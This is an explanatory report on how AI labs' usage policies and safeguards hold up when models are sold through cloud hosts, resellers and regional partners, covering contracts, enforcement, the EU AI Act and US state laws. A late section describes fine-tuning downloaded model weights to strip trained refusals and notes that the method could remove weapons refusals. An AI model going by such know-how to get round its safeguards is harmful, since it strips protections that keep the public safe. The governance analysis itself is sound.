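# Keeping AI safety policies consistent across resellers, local partners and regional subsidiaries

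## How a frontier model reaches customers, and which rules should follow it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train these models and sell access to them, mostly as an online service. A customer sends text, called a prompt, to a server. The server runs the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and sends back an answer, or output. The company that trained the model also writes rules about what people may use it for. But another company often runs the servers, or bills or looks after the customer, and the rules then have to reach the customer through that company.

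A frontier model can reach customers through cloud platforms, which rent out computing over the internet, or through national IT firms, government suppliers and makers of ordinary software. A lab's policies are consistent if customers face the same rules, and about the same risk of being caught breaking them, whichever of these companies they buy from.

### The parties and the two kinds of policy

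The lab is the company that trains the model and writes the original policies. The host runs the servers that answer requests, and may be the lab, a cloud platform or a local partner. A reseller has permission from the lab or the host to sell access to a model it did not make. A local partner is an independent company or public body that adapts, runs or sells the model in one country or sector. A regional subsidiary belongs to the lab or the host and sells or supports its owner's services in one country or region. The customer signs the contract for the service. The end user types the prompt, and may be the customer's employee or a member of the public who has never heard of the lab.

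Company names and office addresses do not reliably indicate these roles. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes Anthropic's contract for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under that contract, a bank in Frankfurt signs with a subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, while a bank in Seoul signs with the American company, Anthropic, PBC, even though Anthropic has an office in Seoul.

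The policies come in two kinds. A usage policy is the lab's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Safeguards are the technical and human measures that prevent or detect misuse. A reseller can easily copy a usage policy word for word, but only some safeguards transfer with the model, such as its training to refuse certain requests. Others depend on the host's machines and staff, including classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse), account monitoring and human review of flagged cases. If a new host takes over the model, somebody has to build those again.

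The usage policy should follow the model everywhere, because help with a cyberattack does the same damage whichever company sells access. For safeguards, it is more sensible to require that they catch about the same misuse on every route than to require identical parts. Price, support language and release dates can vary freely. Settings that are both commercial and protective are harder to classify. The obvious example is how long a host stores prompts, because a bank sees stored prompts as a leak risk, while an investigator sees them as the only evidence.

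### Five routes to a customer

A route is one path by which a customer reaches a model, and it depends on who contracts, who hosts and who monitors.

| Route | Who signs with the customer | Who hosts | Who can see prompts | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| A lab-run service bought through a cloud (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | The lab for use of the model, the cloud for the account and the bill | The lab, often on the cloud's machines | The lab | The lab, or the cloud by closing the account |
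| A cloud-run service (Claude on Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's models on Azure) | The cloud, and for Claude on Bedrock the lab as well | The cloud | The cloud, within limits it publishes | The cloud; on Bedrock, Anthropic also has a right to suspend |
| A partner-run or isolated installation | Usually the local partner | The partner, or the customer on its own machines | The partner or the customer | The partner; the lab only if the contract or the software gives it a way |
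| A third party's product built on the model (ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk) | The product's maker | Whoever hosts the model underneath | The maker, as a rule, and the host | The maker cuts off an end user; the lab or host cuts off the maker |

The lab's own service is the baseline. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers and their users to comply with its Usage Policy and its list of supported countries when they use Claude. Anthropic writes these rules and also runs the servers, monitors the traffic and closes accounts.

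Buying through a cloud need not change much of that. In Microsoft Foundry, the model catalogue on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Anthropic operates the inference for Claude and processes the data, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two versions, one in which Azure's infrastructure handles prompts and outputs and one in which Anthropic's does, with Anthropic as seller and operator in both. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure and keeps the data inside its own boundary, as InfoQ (2026) notes. The same catalogue therefore offers some models run by their developer and others run by the cloud provider, and a buyer who does not read the terms could easily miss the difference.

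The clearest precedent for partner-run installations comes from cloud computing. Local companies run AWS's two mainland Chinese regions. In Beijing, Sinnet issues the service terms and may ask customers for material to verify that they comply. In Ningxia, customers contract with Western Cloud Data. Terms published by AWS China allow that company to remove prohibited content or suspend service if the customer has not acted within two business days of a notice. A lab that licensed a model on this pattern would depend on the partner for all of these steps. In an isolated installation, the lab would have even less oversight, because it would see only what the customer chose to send back. Poolside, an AI developer, offers deployments that can serve models from the customer's local graphics processors.

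A company that builds a product on a model gets the model through one of the other routes. OpenAI worked with Kakao, a Korean internet company, to let people ask ChatGPT questions inside group chats on KakaoTalk, Korea's everyday messaging app. The person typing there deals with Kakao. Anthropic's Bedrock terms also allow such products. The customer may use Claude to power services for its own users, and it is responsible for everything that happens under its account.

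### Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock

AWS customers can buy the same Claude models through two services. Comparing them is useful because the cloud, the bill and much of the model list stay the same while the host changes. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says they differ in "who operates the service and which features are available".

Bedrock is AWS's own service for running models from many companies. AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each company's models, and the company cannot access that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, accessed through AWS. AWS checks the customer's credentials and issues the bill, while Anthropic runs the model, processes the prompts and outputs, and sets the rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send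 per minute. On Bedrock, AWS does all of this, according to the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*.

A prompt sent to either service can now be processed in an Amazon data centre, so the difference lies in whose software and staff handle it there. Anthropic runs the platform on AWS infrastructure for workspaces (subdivisions of a customer's account) created since September 18, 2026, but may process requests from older ones elsewhere. The two companies describe their roles slightly differently. In its guide, AWS (2026) lists both firms as data processors for the platform, a legal term for companies that handle data on someone else's behalf. Anthropic lists itself as the processor of prompts and outputs, and AWS as the processor of billing and identity data.

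Anthropic also learns different things about the buyer depending on which AWS service they use. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS creates an account with Anthropic, states its name, type, country and intended use, and accepts the Usage Policy directly. Every response carries two reference numbers, one for AWS support and one for Anthropic support. A Bedrock customer needs no Anthropic account but must submit a one-time usage form before first using Claude. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that AWS was keeping this step for Anthropic's models when it opened its catalogue by default. AWS reserves the right to share information about a customer's usage with the model's maker, but not the customer's content.

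On paper, the same rule applies on both services. Claude on Bedrock is "sold by Anthropic", the Usage Policy binds the customer and its users, and Anthropic may ask a customer to prove its identity and explain its use, or suspend it for a breach. In practice, Anthropic has little information to act on. In an archived version of its *Service Specific Terms*, the company tells customers that its technology gives it no access to their Bedrock accounts or the content in them. It therefore cannot see the prompts that would give it a reason to ask for an explanation.

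According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may automatically scan Bedrock traffic for breaches of its own policies and the model makers' policies. For the newest Claude models, AWS also stores prompts for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the ones its classifiers flag. Anthropic has in effect handed part of its enforcement to reviewers at AWS.

Some buyers prefer to have the cloud provider run the model. AWS recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company handling their data, or that need AWS's security certificates, which do not cover Claude Platform on AWS. On Azure, InfoQ quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expected Anthropic's role as operator to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and found the models that Microsoft runs itself much easier to get approved. If his experience is typical, some of the most careful buyers will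 choose the routes on which the lab sees least, so a lab cannot assume that its own monitoring covers its most sensitive customers.

### One request, traced

Suppose a bank in Seoul wants Claude for its security team. It buys access from a Korean systems integrator, a firm that assembles and runs IT for other companies. The integrator resells access to Claude on Bedrock.

The bank and the deal are invented, but each part of the example has a real counterpart. Samsung SDS, the IT arm of Samsung Group, signed an agreement in December 2025 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea and support its users, and by March 2026 Samsung SDS's customers included financial firms. Of the three big Korean integrators, only Samsung SDS and LG CNS may resell that product directly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SI Big 3 Join Forces with OpenAI*. Hanwha Solutions, an energy and chemicals company, already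 uses Claude through Bedrock to meet rules on keeping data in the region. The invented integrator would also need Anthropic's approval, because the Bedrock terms forbid resale without it.

Suppose also that the integrator manages a group of AWS accounts and gives the bank one of them. The integrator fills in Anthropic's usage form once, for the account at the top of the group. According to AWS, the approval then extends to every account below it. If the integrator described its business as IT services for corporate clients, the form Anthropic holds does not mention the bank.

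An engineer at the bank asks the model for working code that exploits a flaw in the bank's payment software. The bank has authorised the test, but a thief could type the same request.

| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Who asked, why, and that a manager approved the test | Whether anyone flagged the request |
| The integrator | The bank's name, its contract and its volume of use | The prompt, unless requests pass through the integrator's own software |
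| AWS | The prompt and output as its servers process them, and the account they came from | That the account belongs to a bank, and that the test is genuine |
| Anthropic | Its own policy, the integrator's form, perhaps some usage figures | The prompt, the engineer and quite possibly the bank |

If AWS's detection software flags the request, AWS sends its questions to the e-mail address on the account, which here could well be a mailbox at the integrator. Somebody there has to notice the message, work out which client it concerns and ask the bank. If nobody replies, AWS may suspend access, so an honest tester could lose the service because an e-mail went unread. The integrator could also send a plausible reply without checking, which could let a dishonest tester keep the service.

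Claude Platform on AWS would solve half of this problem, because Anthropic would process the prompt itself and could judge it against its own policy. But if the integrator signed up in the bank's place, the name, country and intended use on file would again be the integrator's, and Anthropic would learn nothing new about who was behind the traffic.

### Three forms of policy drift

Policy drift is a difference between the lab's policy and what companies apply on a given route to customers. It can occur in the rule, the safeguards or the enforcement, and it can make control looser or tighter.

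Drift in the rule means its wording has changed. Some of these changes are deliberate and public. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, offers a version of Anthropic's terms that limits a federal customer's duties under the data-processing addendum to federal law. This change is mild, since the same document still holds the customer to the Usage Policy. Cloud providers also add rules, so a Bedrock customer must follow AWS's policies as well as Anthropic's. It would be worse if the Seoul integrator gave the bank a one-page Korean summary that left out half the prohibitions.

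When safeguards drift, the rule stays the same but the systems that enforce it differ. AWS offers a managed content filter, Guardrails, as a feature of Bedrock, and customers configure it themselves. Two companies using the same Claude model can therefore have different filters, neither of them Anthropic's. Resellers add layers too. At a launch event, a Samsung SDS speaker presented OpenAI's technology as usable within Samsung SDS's own "security governance system". Such a layer may do a lot to prevent leaks of company secrets but nothing to prevent the misuse that worries a lab.

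Enforcement becomes inconsistent when two hosts detect the same breach and one closes the account that day while the other writes to the customer and waits. Published terms allow such differences. Anthropic may suspend a Bedrock customer as soon as it reasonably believes a breach has occurred, while AWS describes a process that begins with a request for information.

Some of these forms are easier to find than others. Anyone with two contracts can compare the wording. Comparing safeguards requires sending the same prompts through both routes, which takes accounts and some skill. Enforcement is the hardest to check from outside because the evidence is in case files that only the host has. A lab that audits only its partners' contracts is looking where it is least likely to find anything unexpected.

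### Why a go-between may not do what the lab would do

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent has its own interests and knows things about its work that the principal cannot easily check. So the principal may pay for careful work and get careless work without being able to tell.

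A lab that sells its model through other companies depends on each of them to help it detect misuse. When a bank uses Anthropic's model through an integrator on Bedrock, for example, Anthropic relies on AWS to spot misuse, AWS relies on the integrator to answer its questions, and the integrator relies on the bank to tell the truth. Each company earns money while the customer keeps using the model and loses that income when somebody suspends the account. If a serious misuse case becomes public, the lab is likely to take much of the blame because its name is on the model.

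The host also faces conflicting demands, because the lab wants it to look for misuse and the customer wants its prompts left alone. In *Data retention*, AWS tells customers that they always control their own retention policy, but also that some model makers require human review as a condition of access. AWS reconciles the two by letting customers refuse storage and then blocking the models that require it. This is fair, but it works only because the lab set its requirement in advance and the host could enforce it in software.

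Intermediaries are not necessarily lax. A cloud provider has its own reputation to protect and its own rules against abuse, and a lab can withdraw its models. A large provider may detect some kinds of abuse better than the lab would, since it can watch an account's other activity. The lab is not disinterested either, because it earns money from the same customers, and its own enforcement may fall short of its published policy even when no reseller is involved.

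AI labs can learn from three fields that have relied on intermediaries for longer. Export controls are government limits on who may receive sensitive goods, and officials have to enforce them through distributors and foreign subsidiaries down to a final user they never meet, much as Anthropic never meets the bank in Seoul. In franchising, a brand owner depends on independent operators who bear the cost of keeping up standards and can profit, for a while, by letting them slip. Social media companies that outsource content moderation write one set of rules and rely on contractors in many countries and languages to apply it to individual posts, which is the clearest example of the enforcement problem. Unlike these exporters, who can seldom change or disable a machine after shipping it, a lab can remotely update a hosted model or have it switched off, but only if it runs the servers itself or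 has a host willing to act for it. Once a copy runs on an isolated installation, the lab is in much the same position as the exporter.

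## Contracts and laws that pass the lab's rules down the chain

In most legal systems, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. This is the first obstacle for a lab that sells through other companies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "customers accessing Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers", along with the end users of products that include Claude. But publishing the policy does not bind a bank that has never dealt with Anthropic. Somebody in the chain has to either get the bank to agree to the policy or take responsibility for what the bank does. Statutes can impose duties on people who haven't agreed to them, but the recent AI laws place most of their duties on the lab.

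### Incorporation by reference

The usual technique is incorporation by reference, in which a contract makes another document part of the agreement by naming it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the Usage Policy and the list of supported countries this way. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract for developers, incorporate its usage policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing".

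Contracts that refer to the lab's live policy page help keep rules consistent because any prohibition the lab adds there applies without renegotiation. A copy of the policy does not update in this way. Thomson Reuters, the information company, hosts an older copy of Anthropic's policy on its website. In that version, Anthropic told businesses to disclose to their customers that they were using its services to inform decisions or recommendations. The current policy requires disclosure to anyone who is the subject of a high-risk decision, which would include a job applicant who is not a customer. A compliance officer working from the old copy would apply the narrower rule in good faith.

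Companies further down the chain use the same method. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) refer buyers of its business software to AWS's service terms and to AWS's page of model makers' terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records a clause from three software agreements in which the customer accepts "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Under such a clause, the wording cannot diverge from the lab's. But customers may not read the terms, since Hyland's customer has to follow a link and then find the right model on a page that holds terms for at least a dozen companies.

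### Accepting the lab's terms on the host's platform

A lab can also contract directly with the customer on the host's platform. On Bedrock this takes no signature. "By using a third-party model, you agree to the applicable terms", according to the service terms AWS published in May 2026. AWS has retired its separate page for enabling models, and customers may read the licence agreements whenever they like.

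Treating use of a model as acceptance of its terms carries some legal risk. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to terms that the site had only linked at the bottom of its pages. A company with an AWS account would struggle to make the same argument, because it has already accepted an agreement that leads to the model makers' terms. But the engineer who first calls the model may never have opened those terms.

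The lab that made a model does not always have a contract with the buyer, and the buyer cannot tell from the lab's name whether it does. On its page of model terms, AWS lists Anthropic and the Canadian lab Cohere as the sellers of their own models, while AWS itself sells the models of Meta and the French lab Mistral. The Mistral terms cover ownership, liability and data but don't list forbidden uses, so a customer's detailed prohibitions come from AWS. AWS also sells OpenAI's gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and links to a usage policy for it. But OpenAI itself sells GPT-5.6 Terra, and buyers must accept its licence agreement when they subscribe, according to AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*.

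Anthropic has been making its own terms more consistent. In 2024 it had one set of terms for customers on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock, and another for customers on Bedrock (Anthropic, 2024). The August 2025 Bedrock terms are nearly identical to the general commercial terms. Anthropic's service-specific terms now cover Bedrock and Vertex in one clause, which also requires customers to follow the policies of whichever cloud they use. Having fewer versions to maintain makes it less likely that they will diverge by accident.

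### Flow-down clauses and resale bans

A flow-down clause requires a buyer to hold its own customers to certain duties. These clauses vary a good deal in strength. Anthropic's September 2024 terms for Bedrock required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users follow the policy (Anthropic, 2024). The August 2025 version allows customers and their users to use Claude only in compliance with the policy. A company whose users broke the policy despite its reasonable efforts would therefore breach the newer terms but not the older ones.

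Cohere's terms on Bedrock are stricter than Anthropic's. Any breach by a user counts as the customer's own, and the customer must tell Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting the user off. Anthropic's published terms require the customer to report a hacked account, but not a user who breaks the policy. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises developers to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders, but a reseller that ignores this advice has not broken a rule until one of its users breaks one.

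These clauses leave a gap for the invented bank in Seoul, which buys Claude on Bedrock through a Korean integrator. Under AWS's terms, a group of linked accounts is normally for one company, its affiliates and its subcontractors, so the integrator needs AWS's authorisation as well as Anthropic's. An account the integrator creates for the bank falls under the integrator's own agreement with AWS. On the most natural reading, Anthropic's customer is then the integrator, and the bank is one of the integrator's users. If the bank's engineer misuses the model, Anthropic has a claim against the integrator, but it has one against the bank only if the integrator's contract created it.

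A standard legal remedy for this is to name an outsider in the contract as a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign it but may enforce it. For example, AWS's terms for Lightsail, a simple hosting service, give Microsoft the right to enforce the section on Microsoft software. A lab could make similar wording a condition of permission to resell, which would place very little burden on the reseller.

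The labs forbid resale without that permission. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Bedrock had no rule against resale, but the 2025 terms do, and Carahsoft includes the rule in the version for US government orders. Anthropic's Usage Policy also forbids customers to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means". OpenAI's Services Agreement (2025) bars customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. Its older Business Terms also ban trade in API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself to the model.

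A resale ban lets the lab choose its resellers and set conditions for them, but resale is hard to define. Anthropic allows customers to power their own products with Claude and forbids them to resell it, but its terms do not specify whether a product that is little more than a chat window counts as resale. Cohere's rule is clearer. Only the customer's developers may call the model directly, and everybody else has to go through the customer's application.

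### Which rulebook prevails

When the bank's engineer types a prompt, the lab's policy, the host's policy and any rules the reseller has added may all apply. The hosts' lists differ from Anthropic's in length and substance. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) has seven prohibitions that cover all AI services on its platform, including other companies' models. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (April 2025 version) has 21 usage restrictions followed by pages of content rules.

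| Use | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, building or testing of weapons, and no targeting software | No lethal function "without human authorization or control" | No separate item, but a general ban on inflicting harm |
| Tracking people | No tracking without consent, including facial recognition and predictive policing | No "unlawful" tracking, monitoring or identification | No unlawful tracking, no ongoing surveillance without valid consent, and no facial recognition for US state or local police |
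| Sexual and romantic chatbots | No explicit content or erotic chats | No non-consensual sexual imagery and no abuse of minors | No erotic or romantic chatbots, and no explicit content |

No single rulebook is the strictest on everything. AWS's policy would let a defence company use software that proposes targets to a human operator, who decides whether to fire, but Anthropic's would not. Microsoft's code forbids a companion app with a romantic but never explicit character, while Anthropic's policy has no rule against romance as such.

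A customer must obey every prohibition that applies to it, so the strictest rule on each point prevails. Two bans cannot conflict, since a customer can satisfy both by doing neither thing. However, one party's permission does not lift another party's prohibition. Anthropic may agree to looser restrictions with a government customer, but that agreement does not amend AWS's policy, and a host's permission to switch off filters does not amend the lab's. A reseller can add prohibitions, but if it removes one, it takes on a risk it may not have noticed, because it must still comply with the lab's full list.

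The contracts' conflict clauses rank one company's documents against each other, but they don't give the lab's terms priority over the host's. Anthropic's service-specific terms override its general terms, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* override the customer's main agreement with OpenAI.

Some mismatches remain between labs' terms and cloud hosts' practices. Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models when they carry extra rules on data and access. Customers who use one agree that Anthropic "may retain and perform safety reviews on Inputs, Outputs, and other data", including when they use the model on a cloud platform. However, AWS's guide to abuse detection tells Bedrock customers that it does not share the prompts it stores with the companies that make the models. These statements can both be true, because the customer has given Anthropic permission to review the data but AWS has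 not agreed to provide it. When a lab needs the host's cooperation to exercise a right, whether it can do so depends on the host's practice.

### Who investigates, who notifies and who suspends

On its own service, Anthropic handles enforcement itself. Its Safeguards Team looks for violations and may warn a customer, slow or suspend its access, or end the contract. A reasonable belief that a violation has occurred is enough to suspend access, as it is on Bedrock, but Anthropic must then make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Before Anthropic can end the contract for a breach, the customer has 30 days to fix it. OpenAI's Business Terms set a somewhat higher bar for policy breaches, "repeated or material violations", though a credible risk of harm is enough by itself. OpenAI also commits to trying to let the customer resolve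 the matter first.

On Bedrock, AWS handles these steps, starting with an e-mail to the account holder. Its general terms give the customer two business days after a notice about prohibited content, as the terms for Ningxia do, but AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal or threatens the service. The terms allow AWS to pass usage information to the lab but do not require it to. Microsoft's code contains little detail on procedure. Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", remove a customer's access if it judges that the customer has broken the code.

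Anthropic's 2024 Bedrock terms disclosed more about its arrangement with AWS than the 2025 version does. The 2024 terms said that AWS sent Anthropic usage data to monitor compliance, including notices when somebody submitted harmful content, and that Anthropic could "require that AWS suspend Customer's access". The 2025 version simply gives Anthropic the right to suspend access and doesn't mention the notices. AWS still runs the accounts, so somebody at AWS presumably still has to carry out a suspension, but the terms no longer explain how that works.

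If the host does nothing, the lab's published remedies are all against the customer. Anthropic can end the customer's contract, seek a court order, or demand that the customer cover the cost if a third party sues over the misuse. Its remedies against the host are in a private agreement. A lab can also put commercial pressure on the host by holding back its next model or withdrawing the current ones, and AWS's customer agreement lets it drop a service without the usual notice when it loses the licence behind it. But withdrawing a model cuts off every customer on the platform because of one customer's conduct, so a lab will rarely do it. The power to have one named account suspended within hours would be far more useful. The 2024 wording came close to this, although it set no deadline.

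### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts offering a model through an API or a cloud service as placing it on the market. An American lab therefore remains the provider when a bank in Frankfurt uses its model through another company's cloud service.

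The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give certain information, including the model's acceptable use policy, to downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on the model. Privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties, creates no such duty. The Act does not, however, require the downstream company to enforce the policy it receives.

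Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from use, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The lab keeps these duties however customers get access to the model. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

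A lab based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the lab is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office. A regional subsidiary could take this role, and would then have a legal duty to report its parent company's suspected breaches. But the representative has no duty to supervise resellers.

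Hosts and resellers fall largely outside the Act's rules for models. The Act does regulate importers and distributors, but it defines both in terms of AI systems, meaning finished applications, and their main duties concern high-risk systems. A cloud provider that serves another company's model through an API is neither an importer nor a distributor of that model, though it has many duties for the models it develops itself.

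Under the Commission's guidelines, a local partner can become a provider by modifying a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the partner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Adapting a model to Korean banking documents would take a tiny fraction of that. Most local partners will therefore never become providers of the model, even if their changes weaken its refusals, because the test measures only computing power.

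In one situation, a company becomes responsible for a lab's model without modifying it. This happens when the lab has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, but the company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway. The guidelines then treat the company as the model's provider, so a contract clause can change who answers to the regulator.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives labs a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it. Its safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to help downstream companies and users report incidents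 by telling them which channels exist.

A reseller that knows about the channel may still prefer not to use it. The deadlines start when the lab learns that its model was involved, so a lab whose resellers stay silent could meet every deadline and report very little. Deliberately staying ignorant would be risky, because the Act also requires the lab to keep track of serious incidents. But the lab is responsible for finding out about them, and the companies that have most of the facts have no matching duty to share them with the lab.

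The hosts' contracts also pass legal requirements on to customers. AWS's policy makes customers responsible for complying with AI laws and names the EU AI Act as an example. Microsoft rewrote its code of conduct partly to fit that Act, and several of its restrictions closely match the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The code applies to Microsoft's customers everywhere, so a company in Seoul may face a European prohibition because Microsoft found it simpler to have one set of rules.

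### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. A regional subsidiary's sales count towards that figure, but they do not make the subsidiary itself a developer.

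The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This includes supplying a model through Bedrock or Vertex, so the lab must publish its transparency report by the time a new model appears on either platform. The report must state any generally applicable restrictions on use. These duties apply only to the model's developer. A host or reseller that did not train the model has none of them, and neither does a partner whose fine-tuning uses less compute than the threshold.

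Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state must also provide a way for the public to report incidents. A reseller's employee could use it, but the reseller isn't required to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted both a developer's own use of a model and making it available to others as deployment. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same revenue threshold and the same focus on the company that trains the model, but New York gives developers much less time to report an incident, at 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and covers large frontier developers. From 2028 it will require them to undergo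 annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who looks only at the lab's own systems could miss the distribution channels where the lab does the least work.

In all three states the duties fall on the company that trained the model, which usefully prevents a lab from shedding its obligations by selling through somebody else. But 72 hours is a short time for a report to pass from a bank to an integrator, then to a cloud provider and then to the lab, and the laws do not give the intermediaries a deadline. Cohere's clause on immediate notice shows how a contract could set one, and a lab selling in New York has good reason to copy it.

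### What the labs' safety frameworks cover

Large labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they will apply. Some of these protections depend on the company hosting the model. For models that needed stricter protection, the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how they would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This addresses the right question, but documentation is a modest requirement, and Anthropic did not commit to publishing the result for each host. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in February 2026, so the requirement may no longer apply.

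OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists protections against malicious users, such as making the model robust to manipulation, monitoring usage and reserving some capabilities for trusted customers. On Azure, OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft to monitor usage and decide which customers to trust. The cloud hosts have frameworks too, but Amazon's, from 2025, covers only the frontier models that Amazon develops, so it doesn't apply to Claude on Bedrock.

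These documents matter more now because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids materially misleading statements about them. If a framework made a specific promise about third-party hosts, California's attorney general could enforce it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the passage on hosts vague.

### Why a clause needs knowledge and a sanction

Contracts can arguably be the main way to pass the lab's rules down the chain. A lab can change its terms in a month, while a legislature takes years to change a law. The same clause can apply in Seoul and Frankfurt without a treaty. Because the lab has reserved the right to suspend on reasonable belief, it can act before anyone has proved harm in court.

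All of that depends on the lab having some reason to believe a rule has been broken. To enforce the resale ban, it has to learn that the company on the usage form is not the company using the model. The weapons ban is harder to enforce because code that steers a drone around trees looks much the same whether the drone carries a camera or a grenade. The lab needs to see the prompts and have some idea of what the code is for. To enforce a flow-down clause, it would have to read the reseller's contracts with its customers. Anthropic's right to question customers is of little use until it suspects something, and its published terms give it no general right to inspect a reseller's records.

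The sanctions also have problems. The indemnity matters only if an outsider sues, and the terms cap most other damages at a year's fees. Suspension is the strongest tool, but if the integrator in Seoul serves forty clients from one group of accounts, suspending the group over one client's violation would also cut off thirty-nine that had done nothing wrong. The integrator can therefore expect the lab to hesitate.

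AWS's own terms include a clause whose breach AWS can both detect and punish. If AWS suspends the main account in a group for an unpaid bill, it suspends every account in the group. AWS can be that strict because its billing system records exactly who has not paid. Misuse leaves no such record, and a customer may plausibly claim that it was security research. Someone has to recognise misuse in the traffic, or the model has to refuse the request in the first place.

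## Safeguards that travel with the model, and tests of whether they do

A model can refuse a request without anyone having to spot misuse in the traffic or answer an e-mail. Training builds these refusals into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so a host that runs the same weights gets the same trained refusals. Other safeguards, such as filters, are separate from the weights.

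Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* distinguishes the model, the safety system around it, the application a customer builds, and what users are told about its limits. For a lab that sells through other companies, it makes sense to leave user guidance out of this list and split the safety system into the lab's part and the host's part.

| Layer | Who runs it | Same on every route? | How it can diverge |
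|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The lab trains them, and the host runs them with the model | Yes, if the host runs the same version unaltered | An older version, altered weights or a different model under the same name |
| The lab's real-time classifiers | The lab, or a host that installs them | Only by arrangement | Missing, out of date or less sensitive |
| The host's filters | The host, often with settings for the customer | No | Different categories, thresholds and exemptions |
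| Instructions and fine-tuning | The customer or reseller | No | Instructions that loosen refusals, or extra training that removes them |

### Refusals in the weights

Anyone can download the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which carry its trained refusals but not the filters in its official app. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek trained the model under state-mandated constraints. The app's filters also interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Other developers have since fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) so that it refuses fewer political questions but still reasons well. They removed censorship, but the same method could remove a refusal to help with weapons.

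Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, so customers cannot do this to them on their own hardware. A host that holds the weights could still change what it serves. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a host may keep the model name while fine-tuning the model, quantizing its weights (storing them with less precision to save memory), rewriting prompts, adding safety layers or sending requests to a related variant. Any of these changes could affect refusals, though few are aimed at safety.

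### The lab's real-time classifiers

A real-time classifier checks prompts and answers and can block a request, stop an answer halfway or hand the question to another model, which can greatly change what customers see. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 health questions into Claude Fable 5 during the four days in June 2026 when its launch version was public. Anthropic's safeguard sent 243 of them (48.6%) to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and cut off another 21 answers midway. The safeguard rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let Fable 5 answer the same question about high blood pressure.

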